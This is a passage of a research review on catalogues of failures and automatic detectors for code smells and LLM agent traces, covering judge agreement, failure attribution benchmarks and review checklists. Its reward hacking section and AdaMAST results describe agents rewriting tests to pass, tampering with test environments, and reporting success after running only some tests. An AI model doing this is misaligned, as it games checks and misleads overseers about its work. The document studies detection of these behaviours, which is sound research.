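Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so evaluators often compare one model judge with another instead. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label agents' failures in six kinds of task, from text adventures to online shopping. The two models' agreement on the failure category, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.230 to 0.641.

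These conditions favoured agreement, because both models started from the same program-generated draft labels, and Huang and colleagues counted only failures that both models marked as central and placed in roughly the same steps. They attribute the lowest figures to more complex lists of categories, but the number of categories alone can't explain them. The text adventures had only six categories and a kappa of 0.297, while simulated science experiments had 15 categories and a kappa of 0.525. A human expert settled the conflicts before the labels went into the benchmark, which would be impractical for many evaluations of thousands of traces.

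*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) gives a similar range, 0.225 to 0.606, for pairs of judges that assessed agents' use of tools.

An average can also hide a category on which judges never agree. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026) studied how compressing a model changes its reasoning errors. Two model-judge passes over 600 outputs agreed on 71.3% of them, but never on Confidence Snowballing, in which one early error spreads through otherwise sound reasoning. Yet one of the main findings is that this category fell from 15.8% of one small model's wrong answers to almost none after compression. Oladri and colleagues warn that the category is less certain than the others. Their two human raters agreed on it perfectly, so here too the problem seems to be the automated judging.

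A program with fixed rules avoids one of these problems, since it always gives the same trace the same label. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, used one to study the effect of describing the same tools to an agent in different ways. Their program checks seven failure modes in order and assigns the first whose rule applies. For example, it labels a run that reaches the turn limit "livelock", even if the agent also made mistakes that a later rule would have caught.

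To check the labels, Liu and colleagues asked three language models to label 150 failed runs without seeing the program's verdicts. At least two of the three models agreed on a label in 88% of the runs. The models never chose two of the seven modes because those modes depend on technical flags that Liu and colleagues had removed from the traces. These two modes accounted for 45 of the program's labels. Among the remaining runs with a majority label, that label matched the program's 77% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the labels are good enough to compare overall patterns but not to explain individual runs. That seems reasonable for large differences, provided the program doesn't make more mistakes with one description of the tools than with another.

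### Whether comparisons survive the disagreement

Two judges can disagree about many cases and still rank systems the same way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests whether the numbers in AI-written papers match the underlying results. Its two judges agreed at a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51, depending on the set of checks, and one passed 12 of 30 papers on the main test while the other passed six. But they ranked three companies' agents in the same order. Two random rankings of three groups would match one time in six, though both judges put the same company's agents ahead by a wide margin. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) has a stronger result, since its two judges ranked eight models identically, but their kappa was also much higher, at 0.80.

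Beesetty accepts this point and notes that 179 reviewed answers are too few to show whether the ranking of the twelve models would change. However, neither study involved choosing one category from several that fitted. The tie-break alone was enough to reverse the comparison between Mistral-Nemo and Deepseek-r1.

Evaluators can also try to correct a judge's rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to do this with a sample that people have labelled as well. For a yes-or-no label, the correction amounts to:

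corrected share = (judge's share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of cases outside the category that the judge flags. With its original instructions, Beesetty's judge flagged 73.1% of the failures that the first reviewers called Collapse and 62.2% of those they didn't. The bottom of the fraction is the difference between these rates, which is only 0.109, so an error of one percentage point in the share of cases the judge flags becomes an error of about nine points in the corrected share. The method suits a judge that flags too many or too few cases but can still tell them apart, which this judge could hardly do.

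*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge may make different errors on different models' answers, so applying the same correction to every model needs its own justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

### Four checks before comparing failure rates

Beesetty recommends four checks, and most of them are cheap.

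1. Change the order in which the program tests the categories. This catches a "most common failure" that depends on the tie-break, and it takes only one more pass over the stored verdicts. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, ran into a similar problem when testing compressed models that use tools in Polish, and warns that failure labels assigned in a fixed order of priority are less settled than they look.

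2. Report how many failures fit more than one category. This costs nothing if the judge recorded its evidence for each category separately, and it warns readers how far the shares could move. In Beesetty's data the figure was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5, at 10.9%, and that was the only model whose largest category stayed the same when Drift came first. But Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so it may have been kinder to its own answers.

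3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. This catches mistakes that model judges share. With the original instructions, a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with the judge at 0.333 but with neither group of people at more than 0.090, so comparing only the two models would have made the judge look better than it was. An easy sample can mislead too. When Beesetty had reviews for only six languages, the judge and the people found Collapse at nearly the same rate, because the first reviews to arrive were for the languages in which the models did best. A second person per case then helps to show whether the judge or the category is at fault.

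4. If the judge uses a label much more often than people do, find the cases responsible before publishing the difference. This catches broken test items like the one about the puppies. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed that one, because every number was still there. Such defects may be common in difficult tests: when Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. In one benchmark, the software had thrown away the audio recordings, and the agents were failing questions about sounds they had never received. Their draft list of failures had a category for tasks that demand something the instructions never mention, but the two human panels agreed on it so poorly that they left it out of the judge's list.

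## How well automatic detectors find named failures

A catalogue of failures saves more work if a program can find new cases of each entry, because people then need to read only what it flags. Researchers have written such detectors for code smells since the early 2000s, and more recently for AI agent failures. In both fields, some of the highest scores have come from test data that made detection easy.

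### Turning a smell into a rule

To detect a smell, researchers usually pick a few measurements that reflect its definition and set a threshold for each. The best-known rule for God Classes comes from Michele Lanza and Radu Marinescu's book *Object-Oriented Metrics in Practice* (2006). A class has to meet all of these conditions:

- Its complexity is very high, which for Java means at least 47. Each method counts as one, plus one for every branch point, such as an "if" or a loop.
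- It uses more than a few variables that belong to other classes. A common setting is more than five.
- It has low cohesion: fewer than a third of the possible pairs of its methods use a variable in common.

A hypothetical class called OrderManager has 16 methods with 28 branch points in total, so its complexity is 16 + 28 = 44. It uses six variables from other classes. Its methods form 120 pairs, of which 30 share a variable, so its cohesion is 30/120 = 0.25.

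Lanza and Marinescu derived the figure of 47 from measurements of a collection of Java programs, not from evidence about harm. They set the threshold for "high" at one standard deviation above the average and the threshold for "very high" at 1.5 times that. In their collection, these came to 31 and about 47. If a company used the same method on its own code, where classes tend to be simpler, and got 27 for high, its threshold for very high would be 40.5.

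| Measurement | OrderManager | Book's thresholds | Company's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 44 | At least 47: not met | At least 40.5: met |
| Variables used from other classes | 6 | More than 5: met | More than 5: met |
| Cohesion | 0.25 | Below one third: met | Below one third: met |
| Verdict | | Not a God Class | God Class |

Adding three "if" statements to OrderManager would also make it a God Class by the book's thresholds, though few readers would think its design had changed.

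A better threshold may not exist, because any cut-off within the range where verdicts become subjective will contradict some reasonable readers. Nandani and colleagues collected 17,869 answers from students who judged Java code, and used them to estimate this range for two problems. It was a complexity of 4 to 7 for complex methods, and 3 to 6 parameters for long parameter lists.

Tools also use different measurements, which helps explain why the five programs in the God Class comparison agreed on so few classes. Paiva and colleagues (2017), in *On the Evaluation of Code Smells Detection Tools*, ran four tools on several versions of two Java programs and compared the results with a list of known smells. The tools' average recall ranged from 0 to 58% on one program and from 0 to 100% on the other. Overall agreement between the tools was still 83% to 98%, but as with human raters, most of it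 was about code with no smell.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Researchers can train a program to learn the detection rule from labelled examples instead of choosing thresholds by hand. In *Comparing and Experimenting Machine Learning Techniques for Code Smell Detection*, Arcelli Fontana and colleagues (2016) trained 16 learning methods to detect four code smells and reported that the best classified more than 95% of the examples correctly.

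Di Nucci and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Code Smells Using Machine Learning Techniques: Are We There Yet?*, argued that the test data explained much of this success. Each dataset covered only one smell, and about a third of the examples had it, a far larger share than in real programs. The smelly examples also had very different measurements from the clean ones, so a detector could do well by telling large, complicated code from small, simple code.

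Di Nucci and colleagues merged the sets so that each one also contained code with other smells, a smaller share of positive examples, and less clear-cut measurements. They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. On the more realistic data, F1 was up to 90% lower than in the original study.

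Researchers can easily build an undemanding test set by accident. Nandani and colleagues' extended set contains 207,605 pieces of code, mostly clear-cut cases, compared with 5,192 that people labelled because the verdict was in doubt. A detector could do very well on the clear-cut cases just by counting branches and parameters.

Disagreements among the people who label examples also affect the detectors trained on them. One response is to give each developer a personal detector. In 2022, researchers tried this with seven learning methods and about 1,800 judgements by 63 developers, covering ten smells. Five of the methods did about equally well and could usually detect the smells. Accuracy depended on the smell and on how much the developers agreed, so a better learning method would probably not have helped much.

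However, if a developer misunderstands a smell, their personal detector will learn the misunderstanding. Two developers' detectors could also report different numbers of God Classes in the same program. That may be fine for a tool that suggests what code to tidy up, but not for one that counts smells across a company.

### Noticing, locating and naming an agent's failure

Someone checking an agent's trace may want to know whether the run failed, at which step it went wrong, and which category of failure it was. A detector can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others, so a single figure for "detection" can mislead.

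In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with software debugging experience mark the errors in 148 traces. The four marked 841 errors, nearly six per trace. Models then had to read each trace and list every error with its location and category. On web research traces, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located errors with 55% accuracy, but only 18% when the category also had to be right. On software repair traces, the figures were 24% and 5%.

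Detection was difficult partly because the traces were long. The average software trace contained more than 600,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, and three of the eight models couldn't accept traces that long. Some categories were also much harder than others. Nearly every model scored zero on failures to handle earlier context, perhaps because finding them requires comparing distant parts of the trace.

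*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can locate failures without categorizing them. Its benchmark, Who&When, has 184 records of failed runs by multi-agent systems. A model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is hard for people too. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

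The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the responsible step was right 14.2% of the time, while random guessing would have been right about 11.6%. In the longest records, with 93 steps or more, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

### Progress on finding the step

Newer methods do much better on Who&When. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 65.2% for the agent and 41.3% for the step. These figures weight every record equally, while the 14.2% is an equal average of two groups, the short records from 126 automatically built systems and the 58 mostly longer records from a hand-built one. Weighting the 2025 results by record gives about 16%, so the improvement is still large.

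Differences in detector accuracy don't seem to come from model quality alone. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), larger or more capable models were not consistently more accurate when asked directly to find the failing step.

An approximate answer may be enough for an engineer who is going to read the trace anyway. *DeFA* (2026) tests a simple method in which a model reads a record one step at a time. With three models, the method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the records and came within three steps in about 60%. But most of the records have ten steps or fewer, so coming within three steps is often not very hard.

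A detector can also look good because of where the labels fall in a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always names the last step of a run without reading any of it. The rule was right between 67% and 96% of the time on their data.

Most failures in Naagarajan and Streif's corpus of simulated customer-service runs were omissions, in which the agent gave up although it could still have reached the goal. No single step made success impossible in these cases, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. When they replayed the runs, they could confirm a decisive step for only 66 of 596 failures, and on those 66 the last-step rule did little better than chance.

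They recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that ignores the content of the trace. The methods they tested did not beat the best such rule on failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems clearly did on other data.

Another way to get trustworthy labels is to plant the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers produced each one by inserting an error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed. The responsible agent, the step and the category are therefore known in advance. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own.

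All these benchmarks start from failed runs, but a successful run can also contain serious mistakes. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 traces of agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% contained an error, such as relying on a claim the agent never checked. They did not count failed searches or abandoned guesses as errors, since these are a normal part of research.

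They built TELBench from these traces. In it, a detector must pick out the erroneous passages in 1,000 traces of about 12 passages each. They also designed a procedure called DRIFT, in which a model lists the claims the agent relied on, checks whether anything in the trace supports them, and works out which later passages depended on unsupported claims.

| Model | F1 for all erroneous passages: alone | With DRIFT | Finds the first error: alone | With DRIFT |
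|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

Without DRIFT, the models did not do much better at finding the first error than picking a passage at random, which would succeed at least 8% of the time. With DRIFT, the best model still found the first error in only 12% of the harder traces.

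Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors into 18 named faults for their own analysis, but didn't give the labels to the detectors. DRIFT's improvement therefore came from a better way of reading the trace, and we can't tell from it whether a list of the 18 faults would have helped too.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is harder to notice than most failures because the scoring program records the run as a success. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task. For example, an agent whose code fails a test may rewrite the test so that it always passes, or raise the test's time limit instead of fixing slow code.

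*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, an early benchmark for this task by some of the team that built TRAIL. A model wrote realistic coding sessions, and software engineers checked them. Of the 517 sessions, 268 contain at least one of 54 kinds of reward hack.

The best model, GPT-5.2, had an average F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. The researchers call this score a detection rate, but it is not the share of hacks that the model found. The difference is important for Claude Opus 4.5, which had no false positives on single sessions (perfect precision) but missed most of the hacks (very low recall).

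Comparing attempts probably helps because a shortcut is easier to notice next to an attempt that did the task properly. This would be practical during training, when a model often makes many attempts at the same task, but someone monitoring an agent in use may have only one attempt to look at.

The detectors also tended to miss hacks when the user had accepted the result or when the agent had been open about what it was doing.

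RH-Detect, from October 2026, combines material from eleven public datasets. Quan and colleagues tested six fairly cheap models on 5,021 responses from six of those datasets. They mainly report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen clean response. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962.

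Most of this material is easier than TRACE, which may be why the result looks far better than those on TRACE. Among the models with results on all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, the two datasets with long traces of tool use, than on the other four. False alarm rates varied even more. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the clean responses, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%.

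Detectors trained on examples had the same problem that Di Nucci and colleagues had found with code smells. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on free-form responses, and its AUROC was 0.997 on other free-form responses but 0.445, worse than chance, on multiple-choice questions. A model trained on the multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on those and 0.492 on free-form responses. Both models had evidently learned more about the format than about reward hacking in general.

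A detector's accuracy can also depend heavily on what it is given to read. In a small *BenchShield* (2026) test, a model judged 40 runs from the task and the trace, without the scoring program's records. It was right only 36.4% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The trace showed what the agent had attempted, but often not whether the attempt had affected the score.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave their judges much better evidence. Their agents built prediction models from data containing a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but did not help on a hidden one. The judges saw both scores and the record of the run. Two model judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs (kappa 0.872). Kappa was only 0.52 on tasks whose data contained nothing to learn, where a judge had to decide whether the agent had exploited the public test. When developers can build a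 hidden test, it might therefore help them detect reward hacking more than a more capable judge would.

A detector must also avoid mistaking an honest failure for a hack. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable model was better at telling the two apart. The study allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures, which is sensible for an experiment. In practice, a detector at that limit would wrongly flag 400 of every 2,000 agents that failed honestly.

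Finding where an agent cheated is also a separate task from noticing that it did. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues built a benchmark called HackBench to test whether AI research agents can locate a hack, and concluded in October 2026 that current agents can't do it well enough.

On TRACE, GPT-5.2 scored 61% at describing the right category of hack, counting only single sessions where it had correctly noticed one. The tested models had not seen the list of 54 categories, so they described the problem in their own words, and another model compared each description with the correct label. They did best on mechanical tricks, such as changing a test, and worst on categories that depend on the agent's purpose, such as misusing a tool or exploiting leaked information.

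Named categories of failure can help a detector's makers find its weaknesses, even if the detector never uses the names. In RH-Detect, the four strongest models with complete results correctly classified at least 98% of the examples of reward tampering, but only 54% to 72% of those in which an agent interfered with the test environment. The second category had at most 43 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an overall accuracy of 93% would have hidden the weakness.

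### When failures are rare

Failures are usually far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. About half the sessions in TRACE contain a hack, and every record in Who&When is a failed run. A detector that works well on such data can produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

Suppose a company runs a detector on 10,000 traces, of which 1% contain a failure. The detector has 80% recall and flags 5% of the traces without one. It finds 80 of the 100 failures, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 traces, which is 495. Only 80 of its 575 flags are correct, so its precision is about 14%. The same detector would look excellent on a benchmark where half the traces contain a failure:

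| | 1% of traces contain a failure | 50% of traces contain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 80 | 4,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 250 |
| All flags | 575 | 4,250 |
| Precision | 14% | 94% |

A low false-alarm rate helps, but most of the traces a detector flags can still be false alarms. If Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept its 2.2% rate from RH-Detect, it would raise about 218 false alarms in these 10,000 traces. Even if it caught all 100 real failures, its precision would be about 31% (100/318). With GPT-5 Nano's 35.3% false-alarm rate, precision would be under 3%.

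A detector with 14% precision can still be useful. A reviewer who reads the 575 flagged traces will find 80 of the 100 failures while reading less than 6% of the material. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their own detector to rank runs for review, not to replace the review. Letting the detector stop runs automatically would be much riskier, because about six of every seven runs it stopped would have had no failure.

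Counting flags by category without reviewing them would also be a mistake. Suppose ten of the 100 real failures belong to one category, and the detector finds eight of them and names them correctly. If its 495 false alarms are spread evenly over ten categories, about 50 of them will fall in this one. The company's report would then show about 58 failures in a category that had ten.

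## Controlled tests of giving reviewers and models the names

To find out whether the names help, researchers have to give people or models the same task with and without the catalogue, because a detector's score alone doesn't show this. Only a few have done so, and in most of their experiments the names came with something else, such as a request to look for failures, a procedure to follow or evidence about the case.

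### Checklists in code review

In code review, programmers read a colleague's proposed change before it goes into a product. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered new users on a website. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities in the code. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

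Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group got no special instructions. A second learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two got the second group's instructions plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general questions adapted from OWASP's, and the other's had seven questions that all applied to this code. Both checklists covered the two planted problems.

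| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to focus on security greatly improved detection, and neither checklist clearly added to the improvement. For the two vulnerabilities together, the success rate was 12% in the first group, which wasn't asked to focus on security, and 54% in the other three. Braz and colleagues describe the reviewers who were asked as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but eight is the ratio of the odds. Their success rate was about four and a half times as high.

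A checklist could still have a moderate effect that this experiment was too small to detect. On the weak algorithm, the short checklist's advantage over the plain request was seven percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +28. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it, and the groups may have differed in who dropped out.

The reviewers' comments help explain the result. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful. One had overlooked what the program was writing to the log, then read the question about it and went back to check. But others had spotted the problems before they reached the checklist, and a few read it only after finishing the review. Some didn't know enough to answer the questions. One reviewer believed that MD5, a weak algorithm, was a good choice, so a question about weak algorithms wouldn't help them.

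The plain request did name one category, "vulnerability", so a single broad name may be enough to direct a reviewer's attention, and finer names may add little.

### Checklists and procedures in inspection

An older experiment compared a checklist with a list of names alone. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students inspect documents that set out what a program must do. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and reported it under the same title. Teams of three searched two documents, one for monitoring the water level in a steam plant and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, none of them planted.

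Every reviewer received a list of eight named types of fault, such as missing functionality and inconsistent information. Some teams got nothing else. Others also got a checklist compiled from several companies' checklists, with detailed questions such as whether the document defines all interfaces clearly. In the remaining teams, each member also got a step-by-step procedure for finding a different class of fault. The table gives the average share of known faults that a team found.

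| Reviewers | Names only | Names and checklist | Names and a different procedure for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 32 inspections | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals, 12 inspections | 25% | 16% | 38% |

The checklist didn't help the students, and the professionals did significantly worse with it. The professionals' result comes from only four inspections per method, so it is weak evidence that checklists do harm. Taken with the students' results, it is better evidence that they don't help much.

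Teams using the procedures found more faults in total, even though Porter and Votta estimated that the procedures addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. However, the procedures also divided the work among the three reviewers, while everyone with a checklist searched for everything. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of knowing how to look from the benefit of not duplicating a colleague's work. It also doesn't measure what the eight names contributed, because every reviewer had them.

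### Names written into the code

People can also attach a name to the thing it describes. Design patterns are named, proven solutions to common design problems, the good counterparts of antipatterns. In *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (1997) asked 74 students in Karlsruhe and 22 in St. Louis to plan or make changes to two small programs. Both programs had thorough comments. Each student received one of the two programs with 10 to 22 extra lines of comments that named the patterns and marked where they were.

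The first program handled tree-shaped data. The hardest task was to design a class that used the Visitor pattern to count the variants a tree represents. In Karlsruhe, 15 of 38 students with the names solved it correctly, compared with 7 of 36 without them (p = 0.051). Students with the names took longer on average, 58 minutes against 52. Prechelt and colleagues point out that these students worked on paper, where a wrong answer can take less time because nobody has to find and fix the mistake.

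They therefore compared the seven fastest successful students who had the names with all seven successful students who didn't. The group with the names was faster, at 39 minutes against 45, but the comparison favours the names because it leaves out slower successful students from that group only.

The St. Louis students worked on computers and could test their programs. They produced similar numbers of correct solutions with the names (four of eight) and without (three of eight), but those with the names took 52 minutes instead of 68. On the second program, a phone book, the Karlsruhe students scored almost the same either way (20.8 and 21.1 out of 23), so any benefit would have to be in speed.

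This is probably the best evidence from studies of people that a name itself can help. The students had just taken a course on patterns, so the word "Visitor" could remind them of a whole explanation. But the comments also showed them where to look, and Prechelt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find a suitable placebo, which would have been a comment of the same length without the pattern information.

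These students received correct labels already in place, whereas someone searching a trace with a list of 14 failures usually has to locate the failure first. The result therefore supports putting the name in a bug report more than it supports searching with a list.

### Failure lists for agents at work

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest tests on models. The team, which includes some of the makers of MAST, developed AdaMAST, a method that builds a separate list of failures for each system from that system's traces. A language model reads a sample of traces, identifies the agents' roles, and proposes failures of the system as a whole, of particular roles, and of reasoning about the subject. Further passes merge duplicates and drop entries that the traces don't support. Four models then use the draft list to label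 new traces. The program accepts the list once the models' agreement on broad areas of failure reaches an average kappa of 0.75 and the list covers enough of the failures.

A typical entry is Premature Reasoning Truncation, in which an agent stops a long calculation early and gives an intermediate number as its answer. For six kinds of task, two systems' lists shared on average only 14% of their combined entries.

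Changing the list of categories can change how well models label failures. Cemri and colleagues had four models label TRAIL's 117 web research traces, first with TRAIL's 20 categories and then with 29 categories from AdaMAST. Their agreement with human experts' labels (kappa) was 0.516 with TRAIL's list and 0.682 with AdaMAST's, even though the experts had used TRAIL's list. But these figures measure agreement only on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system errors). On the 20 individual categories, agreement was about 0.34.

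To see whether a list also helps an agent do its work, Cemri and colleagues tested two coding agents on 50 real software bugs. They tested SWE-agent, running on GPT-5, in four conditions. In the first, the agent worked as usual. In the other three, it had to pause after exploring the code, after its first edits and before submitting, and check its recent work for mistakes in free text, with the MAST list, or with AdaMAST's list. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in three of these conditions and ran all 50 tasks three times.

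| What the agent used for checking | SWE-agent, one run | Claude Code, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 25 of 50 (50%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) | Not tested |
| MAST list | 34 of 50 (68%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |
| AdaMAST list | 35 of 50 (70%) | 106 of 150 (70.7%) |

With SWE-agent, the pauses with free-text reflection added five solved tasks, and MAST's names added four more. MAST and the custom list differed by one task. If we treat the runs as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for MAST's advantage over free text is from about five fewer solved tasks to 13 more. The true interval may be narrower because every condition used the same 50 bugs, but a single run can't establish either the four-task or the one-task difference.

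AdaMAST also built the custom list from SWE-agent's earlier attempts at the same set of bugs, so the list may have contained hints about them. MAST lacked this advantage, so its near tie seems a fairly good result for a general list.

The Claude Code result is firmer because it covers three runs. The agent with AdaMAST's list solved more tasks than the unmodified agent in every run, by five, four and one. But the test did not include a group that paused to reflect without a list. At each pause, the agents with lists could try up to three times to repair a problem, so some or all of the ten extra solved tasks may have come from the additional checking rather than the list.

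Cemri and colleagues argue that the custom list's advantage came from the particular failures it named. They took the traces from one of the three Claude Code runs, removed text that would reveal which list the agent had used, and had another model label them. They highlight drops in cases where the agent ignored errors in the code's imports or syntax (from four to one) and cases where it never planned to run tests (from two to one), but both fell by the same amount with MAST.

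The most common failure on the custom list was running only some of the tests and then reporting success. It occurred 21 times without a list, 17 times with MAST and 23 times with the custom list. For SWE-agent, patches with unwanted contents fell from 13 to none with the custom list, but cases in which the agent tested its fix only superficially rose from 12 to 14. A reminder may help less with testing because better testing takes more work and some idea of what to test, whereas an agent can clean up a patch as soon as it notices the unwanted contents.

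### Failure lists as feedback for redesign

AdaMAST can also guide a search for a better agent. Cemri and colleagues used a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's program and keeps promising versions for further changes. The model normally works from a free-form reflection on what went wrong, but with AdaMAST it gets a diagnosis that lists the named failures, quotes evidence from the traces and describes patterns across problems.

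| Benchmark | Test problems | Searches per method | Before search | After search with free-form reflection | After search with AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 1 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 655 | 1 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 2 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 30 | 4 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
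| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 30 | 5 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

AdaMAST did better on all five. It also led by 0.6 to 15 percentage points on all four benchmarks that the team repeated with a Gemini model. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain. In three of the four TheoremQA searches, the advantage was one problem out of 30.

Of 655 OlympiadBench problems, the final agents solved 576 after a search guided by free-form reflection, 586 after one guided by MAST and 602 after one guided by AdaMAST. That is enough problems to measure these three agents precisely, but each agent came from a single search, and another search with the same feedback might have produced a better or worse one. The searches also differed greatly in length. The free-form search ended after 26 rounds, while the AdaMAST search ran for 97 and made two of its gains in rounds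 69 and 89.

The redesigning model seemed to use the diagnoses. Before the second of those gains, the diagnosis was that the agent's parallel attempts reached conflicting answers and that its program combined them badly. In the improved version, a checking step that had accepted or rejected answers gave the valid ones a higher score instead. This is a sensible response, but a model could have made the same change after reading about the conflict in plain prose.

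Cemri and colleagues tested that possibility on TheoremQA. They gave the redesigning model the same material in one of three forms: named codes, a prose summary or raw excerpts from the traces. Average accuracy over three searches was 61.1% with prose and 56.7% with either codes or excerpts. Prose was ahead only because of one unusually good search, so the three are effectively tied. The team accepts that codes are no better than prose in a single prompt, but argues that the benefit comes from building a list once and reusing it. Because the prose summarized the output of the judge that wrote the diagnosis, the test can't show whether the list helped that judge.

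The position of the feedback in the prompt affected accuracy more than its form did, though each condition was tested in only one search. Accuracy was 63.3% when the diagnosis followed the test results, 53.3% when it appeared as comments in the code, and 46.7% when it was part of the model's general instructions.

### Using the wrong list

If the particular names matter, a list for another kind of task should work less well. Cemri and colleagues tested this by having a program choose among five finished runs of an agent on each of 89 command-line tasks, without information about which runs had succeeded. The program turned the failures on a list into questions for a language model, combined the answers with 20 simple signals from the trace, and learned which answers and signals predicted success.

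| Method for choosing a run | Terminus-2 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No choice (average single run) | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| General verifier without a failure list | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| MAST list | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| AdaMAST list for these tasks | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| AdaMAST list for programming contests | 73.0% | 70.1% |
| AdaMAST list for olympiad mathematics | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| AdaMAST list for science questions | 71.9% | 72.4% |
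| Perfect choice | 77.5% | 80.5% |

A list of ways to fail at olympiad mathematics worked at least as well as the tasks' own list. Cutting the tasks' own list from 44 entries to five also left accuracy on Terminus-2 at 73.0%. In that test, the program kept only four predictors, and three of them were apparently simple counts of successes, errors and processes the computer had stopped. The specific names can't have contributed much here, although the method was clearly better than picking a run at random.

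In the redesign search, wrong lists did slightly worse than the correct one. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 37.8% with the correct list, 35.6% with a list for mathematical theorems and 33.3% with one for programming contests. Cemri and colleagues say this differs from the selection test because the redesigning model reads the list's diagnoses directly, while the selection program can learn to ignore useless questions. That is plausible, but the gaps are only one or two problems in 40. The correct list reached 42.5% on the same benchmark in the main experiment, so its two results differ by more than the correct and wrong lists do.

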